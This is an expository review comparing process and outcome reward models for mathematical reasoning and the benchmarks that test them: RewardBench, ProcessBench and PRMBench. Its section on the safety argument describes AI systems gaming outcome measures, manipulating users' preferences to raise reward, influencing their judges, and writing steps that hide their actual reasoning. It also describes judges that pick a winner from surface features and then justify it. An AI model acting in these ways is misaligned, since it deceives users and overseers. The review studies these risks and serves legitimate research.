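|---|---|---|
| PRM | 78.2% | 391 |
| ORM | 72.4% | 362 |
| Majority vote | 69.6% | 348 |

The PRM led for every number of solutions, and its lead grew with that number. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the 5.8-point gap would be about 2.7 points. The actual standard error is probably smaller because both models chose from the same solutions.

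The ranking was the same on 234 questions from recent American school examinations and mathematics competitions, with 100 solutions per question. The PRM scored 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. The ORM beat majority voting on the competition problems but did worse in calculus, chemistry and physics. In calculus, it scored 68.9%, compared with 80.0% for majority voting. Part of the PRM's lead over the ORM may therefore be due to the ORM being weak.

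The main problem with the headline result, however, is that the two reward models were trained on different data, with no solutions in common. The ORM learned from 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, with labels from the answer key. The PRM learned from PRM800K, which consists mostly of convincing wrong answers and is about a tenth the size of the ORM's set.

Of these differences, the larger training set should help the ORM, while the selection of solutions should help the PRM. In a later test with smaller models, Lightman and colleagues estimated that choosing convincing wrong answers made each labelled solution about as useful as 2.6 randomly chosen ones. Label quality probably helps the PRM too, since a careful reader can reject faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, which checking against an answer key would miss. The team could not easily remove these differences,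 as training the ORM on a mix of PRM800K's solutions and random ones did not improve it.

The 5.8-point gap between OpenAI's best PRM and its best ORM therefore doesn't isolate the effect of step labels. Lightman and colleagues say that the two training sets are not directly comparable.

### The experiment with a model as labeller

To separate these causes, the team needed the same solutions with different labels. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used the large PRM to label the solutions and trained much smaller reward models, from base models pretrained with roughly 200 times less compute. They sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small policy and labelled each set in three ways.

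The three solutions to the bill-splitting problem show how the labels differ. Solution A is sound, B gets the right answer by striking out digits, and C has an error in its last line. If the large PRM makes no mistakes, the solutions get the following labels, where step labels stop at the first error.

| Source of the label | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key, whole solution | 1 | 1 | 0 |
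| Large PRM, whole solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Large PRM, each step | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

When the large PRM's judgment of the whole solution replaces the answer key, solutions that reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning no longer get credit. Using step labels instead of that judgment adds only the position of the first error. The design therefore separates two advantages of process supervision that the headline result had combined.

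When trained on 200 solutions per problem, a reward model that used whole-solution labels from the large PRM was noticeably better than one that used labels from the answer key. When each reward model picked from 500 solutions, the one trained on step labels did significantly better than both others at every training set size. The team repeated the training with three random seeds. The advantage of step labels is the best evidence in either paper that marking where a solution goes wrong helps a reward model more than marking only that it goes wrong.

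Still, the labeller was a process reward model, which may have biased the comparison in favour of the PRM. Suppose it wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, independently. A sound ten-step solution then gets the whole-solution label 0 with probability $1-0.98^{10}$, or about 18%. When this happens, the ORM trains on a wrong label for the entire solution, while the PRM gets one wrong step label and correct labels for the steps before it. The labeller's errors therefore do more damage to outcome labels, and the damage grows with the length of the solution. The ORM trained on these labels still outperformed the one trained on answer-key labels, but some of the PRM's remaining lead could be due to the labeller's errors.

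The small PRM also learned to imitate the kind of judgement its teacher makes, in the same format, while the small ORM had to learn a summary of those judgements. We can't tell from this experiment whether step labels from people would have the same advantage over whole-solution labels from people.

The grading, on the other hand, probably worked against the PRM. The test still counted a chosen solution as correct if its final answer was right, so a reward model that justifiably ranked solution C above B would lose a point.

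The amount of training data in the experiment is measured in solutions, not labelling cost, and the large PRM could label steps about as easily as answers. Lightman and colleagues argue that the costs are also similar for people when there is no answer key, because judging a solution means looking for its first mistake. That seems right for a proof. But MATH has an answer key, so outcome labels cost almost nothing, and a fair comparison on a fixed budget would give the ORM far more data. Lightman and colleagues leave the choice of outcome baseline to the reader, though they favour the one that uses labels from the large PRM, because they think MATH exaggerates the problem of correct answers reached by faulty reasoning.

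### Whether the two papers disagree

Lightman and colleagues present their work as a response to the earlier finding that outcome and process supervision performed similarly. They list three changes: a more capable base model, far more human feedback and harder problems. The table shows their main result beside the closest equivalent from DeepMind. Both experiments kept the policy fixed and changed only the reward model.

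| | Uesato and colleagues | Lightman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Test problems | 1,319 from GSM8K | 500 from MATH |
| Solutions with human step labels | 1,560 | about 75,000 |
| Starting point of the PRM | the finished ORM | GPT-4 base model |
| Solutions per test problem | 96 | 1,860 |
| Choice of answer | weighted vote | highest score |
| Accuracy with the ORM | 85.2% | 72.4% |
| Accuracy with the PRM | 85.9% | 78.2% |

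The PRM did better than the ORM in both papers, but the size of its lead differed, and several of the differences listed in the table could explain why. OpenAI had nearly 50 times as many human-labelled solutions as DeepMind. It also searched through far more solutions per problem, and in its results, the lead grew with that number. Lambert points out that the ORMs differed too, with DeepMind's making a prediction after each step and OpenAI's at every token. Neither paper varies these factors one at a time.

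The best-known claims from the two papers don't contradict each other, because DeepMind's is about training policies and OpenAI's is about choosing among finished answers. OpenAI didn't test DeepMind's other main finding, that final-answer RL leaves many more reasoning errors, because its grading program checked only final answers.

Researchers have since reproduced the PRM's lead in mathematics under more even conditions. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the PRM led in mathematics but not across a wider range of subjects.

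### The safety argument for process supervision

Some of the interest in process supervision comes from concerns about safety rather than accuracy. Before either experiment appeared, Ought (2022), a research organisation, argued that process-based systems help to avoid catastrophes caused by systems gaming outcome measures. One of its examples is an AI adviser on business decisions. A developer could train the adviser on trades, product launches and hiring decisions, rewarding those that looked good in hindsight by their effect on returns. Or the developer could train it to imitate actions that look good in advance to a human supervisor, who has AI tools to help judge them. The first design rewards any trick that raises measured returns, including tricks that no supervisor would have approved. Ought adds that process-based systems can do work for which no outcomes are available to train on,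 such as long-range forecasting.

Uesato and colleagues give a more exact version. If an assistant's reward is the total satisfaction its users report, it can increase that total by nudging users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If the reward for each action is instead a person's evaluation of that action, a later change in the user's preferences doesn't increase it. The assistant might still influence people, but training would not favour an action because it changed their preferences. They concede that this approach requires someone who understands the task well enough to judge the steps. A developer can use measurements of power consumption and area to train a system that lays out computer chips, but judging each design decision takes an expert.

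OpenAI's announcement of the MATH results, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), says that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, "at least in the math domain", because the PRM picked more correct answers than the ORM. An alignment tax is the loss of performance that often comes with safer methods, and it may deter developers under competitive pressure from using them.

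That claim goes beyond what the experiment tested. OpenAI says that process supervision directly rewards a model for following a chain of thought that people endorse, but the experiment didn't train a policy on rewards. It used the PRM only to choose among answers from a fixed policy. A tax on training could still appear once a policy learns from the PRM's scores, for example if it learns to write steps that score well but don't help solve the problem. DeepMind's experiment did train policies on rewards, and the PRM and the ORM performed about equally.

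The reasoning errors DeepMind measured are more relevant to safety. They show that rewarding only the final answer can leave a policy with bad reasoning that an answer key doesn't catch, which is a mild form of the problem that worried Ought. But the ORM removed much of that error without any step labels, so the result supports considering more than the final answer during training but gives little reason to think that people must label the steps.

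Neither paper provides evidence about tampering, because a policy solving a word problem has no user to manipulate and no way to change the answer key. Uesato and colleagues expect the two kinds of supervision to agree unusually well in mathematics, because a wrong step normally leads to a wrong answer, whereas manipulating a user may improve the rating. If they are right, the near-tie on GSM8K is weak evidence against the safety argument for process supervision, and process supervision's win on MATH is weak evidence for it.

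Much of what is now called process reward modelling would not count as process supervision in Ought's sense, because Ought's argument depends on someone judging each step on its merits. Methods such as *Math-Shepherd* instead label a step by the outcomes of continuations from it, which passes the outcome measure back to earlier steps, along with any incentive to game it.

How training uses the scores also matters. If training maximises the sum of the step rewards over a whole solution, an early step can earn credit by making later steps score better, so the system again has an incentive to influence the judge. DeepMind's PRM-RL avoided this by treating each step as a separate episode with its own reward. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* gives the safety proposal a newer name, "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", which makes the requirement explicit. The supervisor may consider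 long-run consequences, but training may not reward the system for bringing them about.

Process supervision evaluates only the steps that the policy writes down. Uesato and colleagues caution that these steps need not represent the policy's internal reasoning, particularly in domains where deception is possible. Developers could therefore learn little about how the policy arrived at a solution, even if a PRM rated every step correct.

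## RewardBench and tests that rank whole answers

Uesato and colleagues and Lightman and colleagues judged reward models by the answers the models picked from a policy's samples, which requires a policy, many samples and an answer key. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a fixed list of comparisons, each with a prompt, a "chosen" answer and a "rejected" answer. The reward model scores the two answers separately and is correct on an item if the chosen answer scores higher. Accuracy is the share of correct items, so random scores give 50%.

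One item is a question about how often the words "Amazon", "river" and "you" appear in a paragraph about the Amazon. The chosen answer gives 2, 2 and 1, and the rejected answer gives 1, 2 and 1. Both are wrong, because "Amazon" appears seven times. The item comes from a set of chatbot answers that GPT-4 had already rated, with a 9 for the chosen answer and between 2 and 5 for the rejected one. A preference reward model can still score the chosen answer higher because it is slightly less wrong, but an ORM that correctly gives both answers a probability near 0 barely separates them. Lambert and colleagues checked their pairs by hand for a minimum standard of correctness, so items like this are presumably rare, but this one shows that a chosen answer can be wrong as long as it is better than the rejected one.

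RewardBench has 2,985 items, according to the paper's main table, in four sections: chat (358), harder chat (456), safety (740) and reasoning (1,431). Many of the harder chat items pair a good answer with a polished answer to a slightly different question. A fifth section reuses older preference datasets. Disagreement among annotators limits accuracy on such datasets to between 60% and 70%, which is one reason the team wrote a new test. The fifth section counts half as much as each of the others, so reasoning makes up 1/4.5, or 22%, of the overall score.

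### The mathematics pairs

Half of RewardBench's reasoning score comes from code and half from 447 pairs of solutions to math problems, built from PRM800K. The rejected answer in each pair is a solution from the test set that OpenAI's fine-tuned GPT-4 wrote and that contains an error. The chosen answer is the human-written reference solution to the same problem.

This conversion discards most of what the labellers recorded. For each rejected solution, PRM800K shows which steps were right and where the first mistake came, but the pair records only that the whole solution is worse than another. The reference solutions never had step labels, so the pairs also can't show whether a reward model would wrongly reject a correct step in them.

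The conversion also adds a clue unrelated to correctness. In every pair, a person wrote the good solution and a language model wrote the bad one, so a reward model that had only learned to recognise human mathematical writing could get all 447 right. The code pairs have much less of this problem, because the two programs often differ by only one or two tokens. Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that the formats in the reasoning section may contain spurious correlations.

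### How different models take the test

The test closely matches how a preference reward model is trained. In both, the model scores two answers and should give the preferred one the higher score. An ORM can be tested the same way, although its probability of correctness has no clear meaning on a chat prompt with no final answer.

Many chat models can enter too. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and the resulting policy $\pi$ implies a reward

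$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model from which training started and $\beta$ is a constant. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when both answers respond to the same prompt. The reference model matters a great deal. When Lambert and colleagues left it out, the average score of one model, Mixtral, fell from 82.2 to 64.2.

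Pairwise judges pick the better of two answers, which is enough to compute accuracy. They do not score each answer separately, so Lambert and colleagues leave them out of their plots of score distributions. A general-purpose language model can act as a pairwise judge if it is prompted to pick the better answer. It can also rate each answer by itself, in which case it is evaluated like a preference reward model.

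*LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks, from reciting statutes to drafting indictments. Because pairwise judges tend to favour answers in one position, it tests every generative judge twice on each pair, with the answers swapped the second time, and averages the two results.

A judge that always picks the first answer would score 100% on a test that always listed the chosen answer first. If the test runs each pair in both orders, that judge gets one of the two runs right on every pair and scores 50%, the same as guessing. But judges with the same average score can differ in how consistent they are. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time when the chosen answer comes first and 70% of the time when it comes second. It scores 80%, and so would a judge that was right on 80% of pairs regardless of order, but the first judge must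 have changed its verdict with the order on at least 20% of the pairs. This inconsistency matters to a developer who plans to run the judge only once per pair.

### RewardBench 2

By 2025, leading models were scoring above 90% on the first RewardBench. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) made the test harder by giving each prompt one correct answer and three incorrect ones. A reward model passes only if it scores the correct answer highest, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

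The team also changed the prompts. The first version took many of its prompts from existing chatbot tests, so a reward model's training data could already have included them. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts in the second version are previously unreleased questions that people had typed into a chatbot, and the team checked that none overlapped with twenty common tests. The table lists the six domains and the best score in each among the paper's leading models.

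| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer correct | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It has no factual errors | 87.2 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys a checkable rule, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | It reaches the right answer | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | It refuses or complies as a written rubric requires | 96.9 |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the question actually asked | 98.4 |
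| Ties | 102 | Several answers are correct | 90.6 |

Most of these labels record some kind of correctness, so the benchmark tests preference reward models largely on something other than preference. Malik and colleagues chose this deliberately because they did not want to make subjective preferences a target for developers. The mathematics labels are essentially outcome labels. The team took the majority answer among samples from strong models as correct, used a language model to compare each solution with it, and then checked every item by hand.

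In one mathematics item, the question is what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The answer in the correct solution is acute and scalene. The answer in the other three is obtuse, and two of them contain the false statement that 80° is greater than 90°. A reward model gets full credit for ranking the correct solution highest, whether or not it detected that mistake.

The ties domain covers prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow", where a good reward model should score the right answers about equally. Part of the domain score depends on whether every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one, and the rest on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. If a model gives red 3.0, green 2.5, orange 2.0 and brown 0.5, the lowest correct answer beats brown by 1.5 and the correct answers differ by at most 1.0,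 so the model passes both parts. If red had scored 5.0, the spread would be 3.0 and the model would fail the second part. Both the gap and the spread are differences between scores for the same prompt, so it doesn't matter that Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero.

The 25% chance level does not apply to ties. For example, with three correct and three incorrect answers, a random ordering ranks all the correct answers above the incorrect ones 5% of the time.

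Malik and colleagues tested generative judges in two ways. In the first, the judge saw all four answers and picked the best. In the second, it rated each answer from 1 to 10, and got half a point if the correct answer tied with one other for the top rating. Ties were common because the judges made few fine distinctions. The paper reports the better of the two scores for each judge, which slightly favours these judges over models tested in only one way. A judge that can read only two answers at a time would need six comparisons to cover every pair among four answers, or twelve if each pair is also shown in reverse order, plus a rule for cases where it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

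### Why scores fell

Models score about 20 points lower on average on the second version than on the first. Some of that drop comes from the format alone. A reward model that ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one 90% of the time must get three such comparisons right to pass an item with three incorrect answers. It passes 70% of items if its mistakes never fall on the same prompt and 90% if they always do. If its scores for correct and incorrect answers follow two bell curves of equal width, it passes about 78%. On that assumption, the model could lose about 12 points even if the questions were no harder.

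Models rank in much the same order on the two versions. Across 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, the correlation between the two scores was 0.97. However, three of the 17 were deliberately bad models, trained on preference labels with the winner and loser reversed. One scored 6.1% on the second version, far below chance. Such extreme cases raise a correlation. The two scores agreed less closely among models from other developers, and Malik and colleagues suspect that some developers had been optimising for the first version.

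### Does the score predict best-of-N results?

A fixed set of comparisons is useful only if it predicts how well a reward model works in practice. To check this, Malik and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter policy write 16 answers to each question in seven standard tests, covering mathematics, code, factual knowledge and instruction following. Each of 113 reward models then picked one answer per question. The correlation between a model's average score on *RewardBench 2* and its average best-of-16 result was 0.87. The link between benchmark scores and results after reinforcement learning was much weaker.

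A correlation of 0.87 means that the benchmark score accounts for about three-quarters of the variation in best-of-16 results. This is a strong result, but the conditions were favourable. The team deliberately used a fairly weak policy, because stronger policies got so many of the 16 answers right that the choice between them mattered less. The reward models also varied widely in quality. The correlation is therefore good evidence that the benchmark distinguishes poor reward models from good ones, but weaker evidence that a two-point lead near the top will make any difference to a developer with a strong policy.

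### Leading scores

The table shows the highest overall score in each published comparison. Scores can't be compared across rows because the questions differ, and in one case the chance level does too. Two rows come from *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, in which Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared about twenty models, including their own.

| Test | Chance | Leading model | Score | Comparison |
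|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 50% | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 89.0 | Lambert and colleagues, 2024 |
| RewardBench, without the older datasets | 50% | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 | Chen and colleagues, 2026 |
| RM-Bench | 50% | STEP-GRM-Qwen3-8B | 75.7 | Chen and colleagues, 2026 |
| RewardBench 2 | 25%, except ties | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | Malik and colleagues, 2025 |
| LegalRewardBench | 50% | Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.9 | Huang and colleagues, 2026 |

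(When the first RewardBench appeared in March 2024, the announcement, Ai2's *RewardBench* (2024), listed Starling-RM-34B in first place. By the time of the paper's later edition it had dropped well below the leaders.)

RM-Bench uses the same pool of prompts as RewardBench but varies the style and length of the answers, and its results give a reason to distrust RewardBench's mathematics pairs. ArmoRM scored 97.3% on RewardBench's reasoning section. Mathematics is half of that section, so the model must have ordered at least 94.6% of the mathematics pairs correctly, even if it made no mistakes on code. On RM-Bench's mathematics section, Chen and colleagues list it at 57.5%, not far above guessing. The incorrect answers in RM-Bench may be subtler, so style may not explain the whole gap. But it is hard to believe that a model that recognised mathematical errors 95% of the time would do so badly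 on RM-Bench.

Another benchmark, RMB, takes its prompts from real conversations with chatbots and uses a language model to decide which answers are better. A high score on RMB therefore shows that a reward model agrees with the language model's preferences, while a high score on *RewardBench 2* is closer to showing that the reward model can pick the correct answer.

The best kind of model also depends on the test. A small discriminative reward model leads *RewardBench 2*, ahead of the general-purpose judges of 2025, but it scores 70.9% on *LegalRewardBench*, 16 points behind Claude Opus 4.7. Huang and colleagues attribute the weak results of specialised reward models to a shortage of legal preference data. Language may also matter, since a sister model built on Qwen, a Chinese base model, scores 78.1%.

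Claude's lead is hard to interpret. In a blind check of 5% of the legal pairs (about 67), people agreed with one another on only 84%, excluding ties. The sample was small, but a judge that scores 87% may be near the point where its remaining errors are matters of opinion.

### What a process reward model would need

Ai2 describes RewardBench as a benchmark for preference reward models, and the 2024 paper has no category for process reward models (PRMs). A developer could still test a PRM on it, but would first have to divide each answer into steps, which is straightforward for a worked solution and much less so for a refusal or a poem. The developer would then have to choose a rule for combining the step scores, and that rule may decide which answer wins. Outside mathematics and code, it is often unclear what a "correct step" would be. A PRM trained on mathematics could sensibly be tested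 on one of the six domains in *RewardBench 2*.

Even there, the test would not measure most of what makes a PRM different. In solution C to the bill-splitting problem, the first two steps are right and the last is wrong. Suppose one PRM scores these steps 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. The second PRM has given a low score to a valid step and a high score to the mistake. Under the minimum rule, both PRMs still give the solution 0.1, and if both give the correct solution 0.8, both pass the item.

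The test also never includes unfinished solutions. A PRM can be used to guide a search, where its score after a few lines helps decide whether to continue or try something else. A PRM could be poor at this and still rank finished solutions well, because all the mistakes are visible by then.

### Right choices for poor reasons

Generative judges raise a similar difficulty, because a judge can pick the correct answer for bad reasons. Chen and colleagues studied judges that list criteria for comparing two answers, decide which answer is better on each criterion, and then choose a winner. They call their method STEP-GRM, where STEP stands for "Supervising The Evaluation Process". The name is misleading here because the process is the judge's own reasoning. STEP-GRM doesn't grade the steps of the answers, so it is a pairwise judge, not a PRM.

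The team started with a judge trained to imitate a larger model's evaluations, then continued its training with reinforcement learning in two ways. One version got a reward mainly for choosing the right winner. The other, STEP-GRM, also got a reward for each criterion on which its verdict matched that of a separate model. The separate model saw only one criterion at a time and never saw the judge's final choice, so it could not copy that choice. STEP-GRM also learned from good lists of criteria that it could consult only during training. The team tested all three judges on human preferences that came with written feedback.

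| Judge | Correct winner | Match with human criteria | Correct verdicts on matching criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 72.8% | 30.2% | 58.6% |
| Rewarded for the winner only | 74.9% | 27.4% | 54.3% |
| STEP-GRM | 76.7% | 35.3% | 65.8% |

Training on the winner alone improved the judge's choices but worsened both measures of its reasoning. Chen and colleagues think such a judge picks a winner from surface features, such as length, and then writes verdicts to support it. Their training curves fit this explanation. Without the extra reward for individual verdicts, the judge's choices kept improving while its agreement with the separate model fell sharply.

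The last two columns are less reliable than the first. A language model, Qwen3.5-Plus, turned the human feedback into reference criteria and then did the scoring. All three judges first learned from evaluations written by another Qwen model, so the scorer may favour their way of reasoning. The last column also leaves out much of what the judges wrote, because it covers only the criteria that matched a human one.

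The change would barely have shown up in an accuracy test. With 4 billion parameters, STEP-GRM scored 85.3% on RewardBench, compared with 83.5% for the judge rewarded only for picking the winner. On RM-Bench, they scored 74.0% and 73.2%.

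## ProcessBench, PRMBench and CUARewardBench: tests that grade steps

A test needs step labels to show whether a process reward model (PRM) flags the right step. *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025) points out that most reward-model benchmarks lack them. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) lists several that have them, mostly in mathematics, though MR-Ben also covers subjects such as physics, medicine and biology.

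### Finding the first wrong step

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 written solutions to mathematics problems. Given a problem and a solution, the model under test either identifies the earliest wrong step or marks every step as correct.

One test problem is to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solution subtracts 360° and correctly gets cos 208°. It then uses the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is missing a minus sign, and gets 28° instead of 152°. A model gets credit only if it identifies the step with the false identity. If it flags a later step, it gets no credit, even though it correctly judged that the solution was wrong.

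ProcessBench contains solutions to problems from GSM8K (400 solutions) and from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (1,000 each). The last two include Olympiad-level problems. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions, and equal numbers have right and wrong final answers. The models divided their text into paragraphs differently, so a language model redivided each solution into steps of similar size.

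Each solution then went to three people with doctoral-level training in mathematics, who marked the first error with the reference solution available. If they disagreed, up to two more joined, and the team kept the solution only if three annotators agreed. This rule removed about 30% of the solutions, presumably including many of the hardest to judge. Even among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that remained, the first three annotators had agreed on only 48%.

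ProcessBench calculates accuracy separately on flawed and sound solutions, and combines the two with a harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_{\text{flawed}}\,a_{\text{sound}}}{a_{\text{flawed}} + a_{\text{sound}}}.$$

A model that scores 80% on flawed solutions and 40% on sound ones gets an F1 of $2 \times 80 \times 40 / 120 = 53.3$, while the ordinary average is 60. F1 is the harmonic mean, which stays closer to the lower accuracy, so a model that labels every solution sound gets 0 because it has 0% accuracy on flawed ones. The headline score is the average F1 of the four datasets, so GSM8K counts as much as Omni-MATH despite having fewer than half as many solutions.

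(Lee and colleagues later used ProcessBench for a different purpose, to test whether reward models can verify a final answer.)

### Why the cut-off matters

A PRM gives each step a score, but an answer on ProcessBench has to identify the first wrong step, if there is one. Evaluators therefore have to choose a cut-off and treat the first step that scores below it as the model's answer. The table uses invented scores for two three-step solutions to show how much this choice can matter.

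| Cut-off | Flawed solution, scores 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 (third step wrong) | Sound solution, scores 0.9, 0.55, 0.8 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | accepts every step: wrong | accepts every step: right | 0 |
| 0.5 | names step 3: right | accepts every step: right | 100 |
| 0.7 | names step 2: wrong | names step 2: wrong | 0 |

A higher cut-off makes the model stricter, but it can lower accuracy on flawed solutions because a false alarm at an early step keeps the model from identifying the real error. This is more likely in long solutions, which have more steps where a false alarm can occur.

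For most PRMs, Zheng and colleagues used the model's own predictions of "correct" or "incorrect". Two PRMs from the company Skywork return only scores, so the team used whichever cut-off produced the highest F1 on the GSM8K part of the test. This favours them on GSM8K, but the cut-off worked poorly on harder problems. Skywork-PRM-7B accepted 83% of sound GSM8K solutions but only 32% of sound OlympiadBench solutions. The OlympiadBench solutions are longer, which gives more chances for a false alarm, but at the GSM8K rate of false alarms per step the model would still have accepted about 73% of them. It probably gives lower scores to correct steps when the mathematics is harder, which would make a cut-off chosen on easy problems too strict.

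*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses a fixed cut-off of 0.5 for its own model. This avoids tuning the cut-off on the test, and it makes sense for a model that outputs the probability that a step is valid.

A developer could use a preference reward model to score the unfinished solution after every step, but Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so no particular score means "acceptable so far". The developer would have to find a cut-off using step labels, and the result would depend partly on those labels. A pairwise judge has a more basic problem, because it compares two answers and these tests provide only one.

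Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, a model that normally gives one score to a complete answer. They cut each solution off after every step and scored each partial solution separately. The model's F1 was 38.9, higher than that of several PRMs, which they took as evidence that it has considerable ability to find errors. But it also rejected between 42% and 54% of the error-free solutions, depending on the dataset. A poorly chosen score threshold or the model's unfamiliarity with unfinished answers could cause this.

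### PRMBench's kinds of error

ProcessBench identifies the first wrong step in a solution but not the type of error. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) organized *PRMBench* by error type, with 6,216 solutions and 83,456 step labels. They made most of the test by having GPT-4o rewrite fully correct solutions from PRM800K to include a particular type of error.

| Group | What the solution contains |
|---|---|
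| Simplicity | Unnecessary steps, or reasoning that goes in a circle |
| Soundness | A statement that contradicts known facts, a contradiction between steps, a rule that doesn't apply here, or a false claim made with great confidence |
| Sensitivity | A missing condition, or a subtly altered statement that looks right |
| Sensitivity, without errors | A different correct solution to the same problem |

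The score combines two F1 values, one for recognising correct steps and one for recognising wrong ones. Both are F1 in the usual sense, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is different from ProcessBench's F1. For wrong steps, for example, precision is the share of steps the model marks as wrong that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong steps that it marks as wrong.

Suppose steps 8 and 9 of a 13-step solution are wrong, and a model rejects steps 4 and 8. It accepts ten of the eleven correct steps and one of the two wrong ones, so its F1 is 0.91 for correct steps and 0.50 for wrong steps. Its scores would be the same if it had rejected steps 8 and 12 instead. On ProcessBench, which compares the first rejected step with the first wrong step, the model would fail in the first case and pass in the second.

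Song and colleagues weight the two F1 values to separate the models as much as possible, which makes an individual score hard to interpret. They also use a separate cut-off for each model. Their main results give Skywork-PRM-7B a score of 65.1, but another table lists what appears to be the same model at 36.2 and shows it rejecting about 70% of correct steps. A different cut-off or a different version of the model could explain the gap.

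PRMBench's labels can also be debatable. In one item, GPT-4o altered a solution so that it tries to calculate a product of sines using the formula for a sum of sines. PRMBench labels the step that states the formula as wrong, although the formula is a true identity that is irrelevant to the problem. A Gemini model lost credit for accepting that step. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the data and approved over 92% of GPT-4o's changes, so most items are presumably better than this one.

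PRMs averaged 51.7 on simplicity and 60.0 on soundness, and Song and colleagues conclude that simplicity is harder for them. The gap may be partly due to how simplicity is defined. An unnecessary step can still be correct, and teaching a PRM to predict correctness doesn't train it to reject such steps.

### Process models against general language models

A general-purpose language model can take both tests if it is prompted to check a solution step by step. Both teams call a model used this way a critic. It writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict, so it doesn't need a numerical cut-off.

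| Model | Type | ProcessBench F1 | PRMBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | PRM | 31.5 | 47.0 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | PRM | 42.1 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM | 73.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 78.3 | 68.2 |
| GPT-4o | critic | 61.9 | 66.8 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | critic | 71.5 | 63.6 |
| o1-mini | critic | 87.9 | 68.8 |

When Zheng and colleagues released ProcessBench in December 2024, they reported that existing PRMs did worse than the best critics. A month later, a team at Alibaba that included some of the same researchers released the two Qwen PRMs in the table, which beat every critic except o1-mini. The comparison does not account for compute. QwQ's score comes from a majority vote over eight written critiques, while a PRM scores steps without generating any text.

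On PRMBench, the best PRM and the best critics score almost the same. In Song and colleagues' results, the larger Qwen PRM scores higher than GPT-4o and 0.6 points lower than o1-mini, which they tested on only 394 of the items. They nevertheless say that the best open PRMs fail to match proprietary general-purpose models. Three human volunteers scored 83.8 on a sample of 450 items, far above any model.

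The Qwen PRMs still compare well with newer PRMs. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, from September 2026, lists Qwen2.5-Math-PRM as the strongest model overall in its ProcessBench comparison, though the paper's own method does better on the MATH portion. The critics in the table all date from 2024, and general-purpose models have improved a lot since then, so the PRMs probably compare less well with current critics than with the ones in the table.

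### How best-of-N can reward a PRM for missing errors

Zhang and colleagues trained three PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter model, using different sources of step labels. They tested each PRM on ProcessBench and in best-of-8 selection among a Qwen policy's answers to seven mathematics and science tests. Each answer's score was the product of its step scores.

| Source of step labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
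|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two tests ranked the PRMs in opposite orders. The best-of-8 results differ by only one point, so that ranking could be partly luck, and none of the three beat a simple majority vote, which scored 66.2%. But the PRM trained on human labels was much better at finding errors, with less than a third of the training data, and the best-of-8 results didn't show this advantage.

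Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that policies often reach the right answer through flawed steps. ProcessBench shows how often this happened among its solutions with correct final answers.

| Dataset | Correct answers with a flawed step |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% |
| MATH | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% |

Suppose a policy writes eight solutions to a hard problem. Four reach the right answer but contain a flawed step, and four reach a wrong answer. A perfect PRM rejects all eight, so it has to pick one arbitrarily, with a 50% chance of getting the right answer. A PRM that scores only the final answer, and does so correctly, picks a right answer every time. Best-of-8 would therefore rank the second PRM higher, even though it fails to detect flawed steps, which is what PRMs are for.

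PRMs miss flawed steps in solutions that reach the correct answer. ProcessBench has 521 such solutions. A PRM trained on the continuation labels from *Math-Shepherd* located the error in 3.8% of them, averaged over the four datasets, compared with 38.2% for the PRM trained on human labels. The Qwen PRMs that the team released located 53.9% and 58.1%, and no other open PRM in the comparison reached 30%.

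The team also looked at which step got the lowest score in each answer, since that step has the most influence when step scores are combined by taking their product or minimum. For four open PRMs, it was the last step in more than 40% of answers, although ProcessBench's annotators usually found the first error much earlier. Zhang and colleagues infer that optimising PRMs for best-of-N results has pushed them towards judging the final answer, which makes them behave more like outcome reward models.

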